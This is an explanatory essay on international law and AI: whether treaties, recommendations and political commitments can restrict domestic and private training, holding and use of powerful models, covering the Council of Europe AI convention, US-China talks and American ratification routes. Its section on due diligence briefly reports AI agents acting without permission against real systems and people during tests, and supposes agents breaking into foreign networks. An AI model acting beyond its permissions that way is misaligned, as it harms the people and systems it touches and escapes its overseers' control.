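# Whether international instruments can govern domestic or private control of powerful AI models

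## What it means for a treaty to govern who controls an AI model

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. States have used treaties to limit nuclear tests, destroy chemical weapons and phase out substances that deplete the ozone layer. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of those models belong to private companies, which build and run them inside one country. A treaty does not bind such a company the way a national statute does. Whether it applies to the company at all depends partly on international law and partly on the law of the country where the company works.

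### The acts that a rule can reach

Control over a model consists of several acts, and different people may perform them. A developer first trains the model by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data on specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, which are numbers that, together with the software that runs them, make up the working model. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model, change it by further training or pass it on. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access, so that customers send prompts over a network and get replies without holding the weights. The last act is use, by the developer, a paying customer or a stranger who downloaded a copy.

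A rule about one of these acts can leave the others unrestricted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. It counts between 50 and 100 models that were already above its limit in mid-2025, many of them with public weights, and concludes that stopping people from using those models would not be feasible. The draft instead limits how much further training anyone may give them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a broader rule, under which each state would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above a set size.

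Domestic control means that people or organizations within one state possess, train, publish or use a model without anything crossing a border. Private control means that companies or individuals, rather than the state, do these things. A government laboratory that trains a model on its own soil exercises domestic control but not private control. A treaty can govern the laboratory fairly easily because the state that signed the treaty also runs the laboratory. A company is harder to govern by treaty because it is not a signatory.

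### Two levels of law

A treaty creates obligations between states, while domestic law binds the companies and people within a state. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules on treaties.

Article 2 of the convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". An "accord" or a "protocol" can therefore be a treaty, while a document with a solemn name may be only a political commitment, a statement between governments that creates no legal obligation. A company's promise to a government is not a treaty, because a company is not a state. American lawyers use the word more narrowly. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), written for the US Congress, explains that "treaty" in domestic usage generally means only a binding agreement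 that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. Other binding agreements are called executive agreements, though they are also treaties in the international sense.

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform. A narrow exception applies to a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. Article 29 also matters for AI because it makes a treaty binding across each party's entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise. The law of treaties does not limit agreements to things that cross a border.

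The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention. According to Mulligan, its courts and executive branch generally treat the convention as stating customary international law (the rules that bind states through their settled practice) on many matters. However, one witness told the Senate in 2016 that senators disagree on some important points. The American position on how treaties relate to domestic law leads to much the same result. If an agreement requires a statute and Congress doesn't pass one, the United States may be in default towards the other parties.

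Suppose a state joins a treaty that obliges it to license large training runs, but its parliament passes no licensing law, and a company then trains a large model without a licence. The state has breached its obligation to the other parties and cannot use its parliament's inaction as an excuse, but the company may have broken no law. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Discussion Questions*, a teaching text, illustrates this difference with the LaGrand and Avena cases, in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached a treaty on consular notification. A domestic law that conflicts with a treaty stays valid at home, and the state is responsible to the states it has injured for the breach.

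Countries differ in how a treaty becomes domestic law. In a monist system, it does so when the state ratifies it, meaning the state consents to be bound after getting any approval its own law requires. In a dualist system, a treaty has no domestic force until the legislature enacts it. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, associated the monist approach with many civil-law countries and the dualist approach with common-law countries such as Canada. The United Kingdom is also dualist. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Key facts checklists*, Parliament must generally implement a treaty before it has effect in English law. The United States doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but its courts apply only some treaty provisions directly and require a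 statute for the rest.

*Domestic Application of Treaties* (Sloss, 2011) found that, in practice, courts in both monist and dualist countries play almost no part in enforcing treaty provisions that concern only relations between states. When a provision concerns a government's dealings with private parties, the courts' role depends heavily on how willing judges are to apply treaties. Sloss found no significant correlation between that willingness and whether a country is classified as monist or dualist.

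### Three model clauses

How a treaty phrases its restriction affects every later step. Three model clauses, none of them the text of an actual treaty, bring out the differences:

- Clause A: Each party shall prohibit any person in its jurisdiction from training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or holding the weights of such a model, without a licence.
- Clause B: No person shall train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or hold the weights of such a model, without a licence.
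- Clause C: No party shall permit the transfer of the weights of such a model to another state without authorisation.

Clause A obliges each state to create a prohibition, and a company has nothing to violate until the state does so. Both published drafts described above take this form. Scher and colleagues, for example, would have each party "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. They expect national legislation to follow, as it did in the United States after ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clause B has the same content but addresses the developer directly. In a monist country it could in principle become a prohibition on the day the treaty takes effect there, although someone would still have to set up a licensing office. Clause C, like Clause A, addresses governments, but it covers only what leaves the country.

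| Act | Clauses A and B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Licence required | Not covered |
| Holding the weights | Licence required | Not covered |
| Publishing the weights | Not named, but anyone who downloads them needs a licence to hold them | Covered if a download from abroad counts as a transfer |
| Selling access over a network | Not covered, unless the licence sets conditions on it | Not covered, since the weights stay where they are |
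| Using the model through such access | Not covered, unless the licence sets conditions on it | Not covered |

None of the three clauses regulates access directly. A government that wanted to limit which customers may use a powerful model would have to write those limits into the developer's licence under clause A or B, or negotiate a different clause.

The figure of 10^26 is only illustrative. It refers to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that most of them rely on a training compute threshold, which can serve as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set their ban at 10^24 operations, a hundred times lower than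 the illustrative figure, and call their numbers guesses. Miotti and Wasil also start at 10^24, with the parties meeting at least once a year to review the limit. Any fixed limit becomes outdated as better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that pace, they would need roughly 190 years to reach a limit of 10^26. The "person" who trains a model in clauses A and B is therefore likely to be an organisation with a large data centre, usually a company. Holding the weights takes far fewer resources, so the person who holds them may be a student once they are public.

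### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue from three premises that treaties cannot limit domestic access to powerful AI models. The premises are that states will not ratify a treaty that restricts such models, that the international regimes for dangerous goods and technology, such as the Arms Trade Treaty, cover only movement across borders, and that a treaty has no domestic force if no legislature has implemented it.

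The premise about ratification is a forecast, and it has some support even among advocates of a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. McBride and Thierer (2025) oppose any binding AI treaty in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, arguing that the United States leads in AI and would be foolish to constrain itself.

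The premise about transfers is a claim about the text of existing agreements. A future AI treaty that followed their pattern would look like clause C, and it would not cover a company that trained a model in one country and kept the weights there. The premise about domestic force is a claim about law. In a dualist country, it follows from the definition of dualism. In the United States, it holds for treaty provisions that courts do not apply directly. Mulligan writes that these provisions bind the country internationally but create no rights or obligations that American courts will enforce, and that existing domestic law continues to govern.

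If one premise fails, the sceptic can fall back on the next. If the Senate did approve an AI treaty, the sceptic could reply that it covered only exports. If it also covered domestic training, the sceptic could reply that Congress had passed no statute to carry it out. Refuting the argument requires finding, or at least describing, a single instrument that is a counterexample to all three premises.

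McBride and Thierer also raise doubts about compliance. They argue that to check whether a rival was complying with an AI treaty, states would need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and they think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant it. They also expect governments to cheat when their security is at stake. The sceptic's three premises would matter even if every state complied, because they concern whether a treaty legally binds private persons.

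### The opposite fear

Other critics worry that a government could use a treaty to impose domestic restrictions on companies and citizens that it could never get through the legislature. American procedure gives this worry some support, because the president and the Senate make treaties without a vote in the House of Representatives. A self-executing treaty provision, one that courts apply without further legislation, has the same rank as a federal statute. If clause B were such a provision, an American developer could be subject to a licensing rule on which the House had never voted.

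The worry is much older than AI. In the 1950s, Senator John Bricker of Ohio led an effort to amend the Constitution in response to a 1920 Supreme Court decision that let Congress use a treaty to regulate matters otherwise reserved to the states. One version, as Mulligan recounts, would have given treaties domestic effect only through legislation that would have been valid without a treaty, but no version passed.

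In the AI debate, the fear is mostly about free speech and foreign influence. McBride and Thierer argue that an agreement limiting what AI systems can do could also limit speech and access to knowledge, and they ask what would happen if other countries pressed the United States to give up some First Amendment protection in advance. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the site, and either could refuse. The head of an international technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, at first only the United States and China, approved it. An American company could therefore face tighter limits on training for a month without any act of Congress.

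### Five conditions

Treaty sceptics and critics who fear an overreaching treaty disagree about the same series of legal steps. An international instrument limits what companies and people may do with a model in a given country only if it meets five conditions. The conditions come in this order because if one is not met, the later ones matter little.

1. The instrument is binding, meaning that it creates obligations under international law, whatever its title.
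2. The state has ratified it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent.
3. Its text covers domestic conduct, as clauses A and B do, and not only transfers abroad.
4. It has force in domestic law, either directly or through a statute that carries it out.
5. The country's constitution permits the restriction. In the United States every international agreement ranks below the Constitution.

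## Which international AI instruments are legally binding

Governments have issued many principles, recommendations and declarations on AI since 2018, but few of these texts create obligations under international law. A text is binding if the governments behind it intended it to be. Lawyers infer that intention from its wording, its form and its provisions on entry into force.

### The test for a binding instrument

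Negotiators usually write that the parties "shall" do something when they want to create an obligation, and "should" or "intend to" when they don't. British officials also use "parties", "articles" and "entry into force" in treaties, but "participants", "paragraphs" and "come into effect" in memorandums of understanding. A treaty also normally sets out how states consent to be bound, how many must consent before it takes effect, and how a party can leave.

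An informal document can still create legal obligations. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice had to decide the legal status of the minutes of a 1990 meeting, which the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude an agreement. The court relied on the text instead, found that it listed commitments the governments had accepted, and held that the minutes were an international agreement.

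Conversely, a binding treaty can contain provisions that do not require anyone to do anything. At the end of the 2015 Paris climate negotiations, the United States objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide emission cuts, and the final text uses "should". The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, has an article on AI, but its parties only "shall endeavour to promote" ethical governance frameworks, so a party that tried and failed would not be in breach. Lawyers therefore have to check whether each provision is binding, as well as the instrument. Clauses A, B and C all use "shall" and would create obligations in a treaty. If clause A used "should" instead, it would not require any government to license anyone.

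The most widely supported international AI instruments are recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy economies, adopted one in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted another in 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as political commitments. The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, but it is EU legislation, not an agreement that other states can join.

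| Instrument | Who agreed to it | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | 38 members and eight other states | Political commitment |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | 193 states | Political commitment |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | 21 signatories, of which two have ratified | Treaty, not yet in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | UN General Assembly | Resolution that creates two forums but no duties to regulate AI |
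| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Two governments | Political commitment |
| US-China understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | Two governments, by one side's oral account | No published text |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | The US president and six companies | Not an international instrument |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention clearly meets the test for a binding instrument, because its main provisions begin "Each Party shall" and its final clauses govern ratification, entry into force and withdrawal.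 However, it is not yet in force, so nobody is bound to carry out its provisions.

The Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*: the European Union, fifteen Council of Europe member states (among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine), and Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States. A signatory must also ratify the treaty to be bound by its obligations.

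Nobody had ratified the convention when Golpayegani and colleagues described it in March 2026. The European Union ratified it on 15 May, as the Council of Europe recorded at the time. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from the Council of Europe's treaty office. The Council of Europe listed no further action on the convention in November.

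The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. Three more are needed, and at least two must come from member states, because the European Union counts towards the five but is not a member state. After the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the remaining three all came in December 2026, it would enter into force in April 2027.

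EU countries will probably not supply the missing ratifications. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, concluded that the Union has exclusive competence over the convention and that only the Union should become a party. The 27 countries could join separately only if the Union fails to get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention. The conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention enters into force, so this exception cannot help bring it into force. The missing member-state ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the fourteen other Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Norway and the United Kingdom.

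China can't join the convention yet. According to a note by the Council of Europe (2025), its member states, the European Union and the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations may sign. Other states can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. The eleven include the United States but not China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that five of the eleven were Latin American and none was African.

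### What the convention requires for private companies

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the whole convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For the activities of all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. A company that develops a model for the commercial market normally comes under Article 3(1)(b). Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way the treaty covers public and private actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe.

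A party can carry out the second duty by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, but can change its declaration later. Norway chose the first option when it signed, and Ukraine chose the second. The European Union declared that it would apply the chapters to private actors through the AI Act. It limited this to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, a list that does not include training a model or holding its weights.

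The second option is very loose. The Council of Europe explains in its commentary on the convention that the duty to address private risks is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and that administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough. A government could therefore ratify the convention, choose the second option, publish guidance for companies and argue that it had complied. Other parties could object that guidance alone did not address the risks, but the convention gives them no court to take the dispute to, only negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about private actors, which at least gives the other parties a basis for criticism.

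### National security and general-purpose models

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with applicable international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention altogether. The security exemption depends on an activity's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. Ordinary policing stays within the convention unless national security is at stake.

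The convention's national-security exemption is wide for powerful models. A government can restrict a model because hackers could use it to attack power grids, or run the model for its own intelligence service, and describe either as protecting national security. The EU's ministers went further than the convention requires by telling the European Commission, which represents the Union in the Conference of the Parties, not to discuss national-security uses of AI there.

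The convention also has no rules specifically for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It covers AI "systems", and its definition is broad enough to include a chatbot built on such a model. But it doesn't limit training compute, require a licence or restrict who may hold weights. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and kept it in the laboratory would normally fall outside the convention, although clause A would require the company to have a licence.

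Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence comes closest to restricting powerful models. It requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those values. It does not have to impose either, and the provision concerns uses of AI, not possession or training. Ratification by the United States would not by itself require American developers to get permission to train or keep a model.

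The convention weakens the sceptic's claim that international regimes cover only movement across borders. Its duties cover conduct inside each party's territory, including by private companies, whether or not anything is exported. These duties protect human rights and democracy, and governments have left themselves wide discretion in how to perform them.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading developers, have no AI treaty with each other. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American government said both sides had agreed to the name. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and called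 the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

The disagreement over the name is minor, but it is evidence about the arrangement's form. The governments in *Qatar v. Bahrain* had signed one set of minutes, which a court could examine for commitments. The United States and China described their talks in separate statements, and the reported wording commits them to talk and to keep a channel open, but not to restrict a model or regulate a developer. The arrangement is best classed as a political commitment.

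In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary reported a further understanding with China, on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement contains it. Oral agreements can bind states, and Article 3 of the Vienna Convention preserves whatever legal force they have. In *Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat, but the minister had recorded his words in writing. Without a text or an agreed record, nobody can establish what China and the United States accepted in November, or whether they meant to be bound. In 2024, the White House published an account of a meeting at which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments could quote that commitment, although it was also political.

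Even if the November understanding were binding, it would have little effect on private control of AI models, because it would limit only what two armed forces do with AI. Companies could still train, sell or publish models.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The dialogue brings together governments and other participants, with its first two meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

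General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, though decisions on the UN's own budget and organisation are binding. The Assembly can create a panel and pay for its staff, but it cannot use the panel's findings to oblige a state to license training runs. Neither the Assembly nor the panel can inspect a data centre or require a company to provide information. The panel's reports could still help later negotiators agree on facts, such as which abilities make a model dangerous.

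### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

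Despite its name, the White House Accord is not an international instrument, because only one state takes part. Making its promises enforceable would not change this. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* case (1952), the United Kingdom argued that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was also a treaty between the two governments. The International Court of Justice held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. The Accord's six signatories are all American companies, so the case for calling it international is even weaker. Other states have no right under the Accord to complain if a company dismisses its auditor.

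The accord covers domestic and private conduct, which most international texts do not address. Its effect depends on whether the companies are willing to keep their promises and on any pressure the American government applies through its domestic powers.

### What political commitments can still do

A political commitment doesn't need ratification, so it takes effect much faster than a treaty. Governments can also revise it without reopening a legal text. An incident channel between the US and Chinese governments may be useful during an emergency even if neither has a legal duty to answer. If one side stops answering, the other can withdraw cooperation or criticise it publicly, but cannot claim a breach of law.

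Regulators can also turn a political text into domestic law. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has published capital standards since 1988. These standards have no legal force of their own, but many governments wrote them into binding rules for private banks. The Council of Europe's AI convention bases its definition of an AI system on the OECD's, so wording from a recommendation is now part of a treaty.

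There is less evidence that AI commitments have led to binding duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues examined the provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. International discussion may have helped governments settle on similar topics, though the study cannot establish that it did. It has not yet led most of them to impose duties on developers.

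*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* that the European Parliament has called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, though the Parliament's resolution is only a political statement.

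A government can occasionally bind itself through a public statement, without any agreement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself legally when its president and ministers publicly announced an end to atmospheric tests. The court required a clear intention to be bound. A president who promised other states that his country would license every large training run might meet that standard, but a promise to hold talks would not.

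### Whether states have duties without a treaty

Customary international law binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. One customary duty, known as due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

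The duty also requires states to regulate private companies. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State, and ordered limits on how the smelter operated. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and enforce them with some vigilance, including against private operators. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court again said that due diligence includes regulating private actors.

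By analogy, a state could breach the duty if it knew a developer's AI agents were breaking into foreign computer networks and did nothing, despite having the means to stop them. It is becoming harder for states to claim they did not know. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

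Governments disagree about how far the duty extends to harm done through computer networks. In 2015, a group of UN experts set out a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" their territory to be used for wrongful acts through information technology. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that the choice of a non-binding norm indicated there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. Many legal scholars and several other governments say the general duty already applies there. The British argument is strong against a specific rule for cyberspace, but it does not explain why a long-standing general duty should not apply to a new technology.

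Even on the broader view, due diligence is a poor substitute for clause A. It requires reasonable care but lets each state decide how to provide it, so a government could choose inspections, liability rules or security standards instead of licences. It covers only serious harm to other states, so it does not apply to a model whose effects are purely domestic. Enforcement may also come too late. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. If courts treated AI harm the same way, another state would have no claim over an unlicensed model until it had caused serious damage.

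## Ratification: how a state becomes bound

A treaty usually binds a state only after the state has signed and ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. Each step can take years, and a treaty can stall at any of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature in 1996. The United States and China signed it that year, but neither has ratified it, and it is still not in force.

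### From signature to entry into force

After negotiators agree on a text, representatives of each government sign it. In most modern treaties, signing expresses support but does not create the treaty's main obligations. The state then gets whatever approval its own law requires and ratifies by depositing a formal document with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may also agree that signature alone, or an exchange of letters, will bind them. Two governments could therefore conclude a binding AI agreement in a day if their domestic laws allowed it.

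A treaty's terms determine when it enters into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications. The test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. An AI treaty that needed only a few ratifications would enter into force quickly, but its parties might then have to restrict their developers while the United States or China remained unbound. Requiring both countries to ratify would avoid that problem but give each a veto.

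Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Signing a treaty that contained clause A would not oblige a government to start licensing developers. But if the government published the weights of its own very powerful model a week after signing, other signatories could plausibly allege a breach, because nobody could recall the copies and a licence for holding the weights would be almost pointless. Their case would be weaker if a private company published the weights, because Article 18 binds the state, and the state would only have failed to intervene. A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it will not join, as the United States did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

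States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. The United States has done this with a maritime boundary treaty between it and Cuba. The treaty went to the Senate in 1978, and Mulligan notes that the executive branch has kept the boundary in effect through a series of two-year executive agreements.

### The three American routes

The United States can enter a binding agreement in three main ways.

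| Route | Who must agree | Usual subjects | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate advice and consent | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Arms control, mutual defence, extradition, human rights, tax | In practice, the president alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and ordinary majorities in both houses | Trade, postal services, military aid | Disputed, but presidents have claimed the power |
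| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Recognition of governments, settlement of claims against foreign states | The president alone |

More than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, according to estimates that Mulligan cites. That figure covers both kinds in the table and agreements a president makes under the authority of an earlier treaty. An AI treaty could grant such authority, letting the president accept later changes to a training limit without another Senate vote. Senate approvals have become rare. The Senate approved 182 treaties from 1985 to 2000, but only 13 from 2009 to 2015.

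The Senate votes on a resolution of advice and consent to a treaty, and the president then decides whether to ratify it. According to a Senate procedure manual from the US Government Publishing Office, amendments to a treaty need only a simple majority, while the final resolution needs two thirds. Opponents who lack a majority against a treaty might still win one for an amendment that other countries would refuse to accept.

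Congress first authorised executive agreements in 1792, for the exchange of mail with foreign post offices. It later used the same route for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The Supreme Court has never directly ruled on whether these congressional-executive agreements are constitutional. Some scholars consider them a complete alternative to treaties, while others argue that agreements on subjects such as arms control must go to the Senate as treaties. When opponents of NAFTA sued, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice of route was a political question that courts should not decide. The president and Congress therefore have considerable freedom to decide between themselves which route to use.

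### The Senate arithmetic

The two-thirds rule counts only the senators present, so the number of votes needed depends on attendance. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the test ban treaty and 51 voted against, while Robert Byrd of West Virginia voted "present". The treaty needed 67 votes, according to the USIS Washington File's *Congressional Report, Wednesday, October 13* (1999), a US government news report, so it fell 19 short.

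Only four Republicans supported the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* attributed the defeat partly to political misjudgments. Democrats had campaigned to get the treaty out of committee without having the votes to pass it, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, responded by scheduling a vote. Last-minute efforts to postpone the vote failed.

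The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities came much closer. On 4 December 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 in favour. With 99 senators present, it needed 66 votes (Human Rights Watch 2012), so it fell five short. Wireless RERC's *Senate Votes No on the U.N. Convention on the Rights of Persons* (2012) reports that opponents argued the convention could infringe American sovereignty and make it harder for parents to home-school disabled children. Supporters replied that ratification would not change American law. Supporters of Clause A could not offer that reassurance, because the clause would require a new licensing system for private developers.

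The 61 Senate votes for the disability convention would have been enough for a congressional-executive agreement, even with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to overcome. The House would also have had to agree. The test ban treaty, with 48 votes, would have failed by either route.

These defeats are unusual for arms control. In the sixty years to 2015, the United States signed about twenty agreements that affected its weapons or military activities, and the test ban was the only one the Senate voted down. Three others would probably have been defeated but never came to a vote. In 1997, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* records that 29 Republicans joined all 45 Democrats in favour.

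### Calls for an agreement with China

In September 2026, before President Trump met President Xi, several members of Congress asked Trump to negotiate over AI. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "comprehensive treaty" that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

On 23 September, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland sent Trump a more cautious letter. They wanted a formal agreement on how developers build, test and use advanced models, with a way to verify compliance, according to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS. They asked Trump to consider a mutual pause but did not demand one, and they wanted Congress and the companies to keep working on domestic safeguards during any talks. The seventeen are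 about a quarter of the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty if all 100 vote.

Sanders and the seventeen senators cited nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Sanders pointed to the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5. The treaty is a good precedent for agreement between rivals, but it covered missiles that the two governments owned. Since companies own most powerful AI models, an AI treaty would also need a way to bind private owners.

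The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Common Dreams reported that Trump, responding to the warnings of September 2026, said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Later that month, however, his government agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. It therefore seems to object to restrictions on American developers and to international control, but not to all negotiation.

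Chang Jun Yan, a scholar of military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that a deal to slow AI was "next to impossible", because each country treats the technology as a core national security interest.

### Which route an AI agreement could take

The State Department uses eight criteria to choose between a treaty and an executive agreement. They include the risks to the nation as a whole, any intended effect on state laws, the need for new legislation, past practice and the preference of Congress. An incident channel that the executive branch can run with its existing staff would suit a sole executive agreement. The criteria point to involving Congress in Clause A, because it would impose duties across a whole industry, might override state AI laws and would probably need a federal statute.

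A 1961 US law, as amended, could also apply. It generally bars the executive branch from obliging the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation. The law might not cover a limit on private training runs alone, but it would be much more likely to apply if the limit also covered military laboratories. When the Senate approved several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider such agreements only as treaties. In 1972, however, the United States used a congressional-executive agreement for a five-year limit on American and Soviet missiles.

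For clause A, the practical advantage of the congressional-executive route is that a single statute could approve the agreement and create the licensing system, without the votes of 67 senators. The treaty route would probably require the House to vote on a licensing statute too, and the executive branch normally delays ratification of a treaty until the necessary legislation is in place. But senators who consider arms control their prerogative might vote against a combined bill for that reason alone.

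### Whether the president could restrict developers alone

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents exchanged letters promising to stop companies from using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and Congress did nothing. The American president would still need legal authority to stop an American company.

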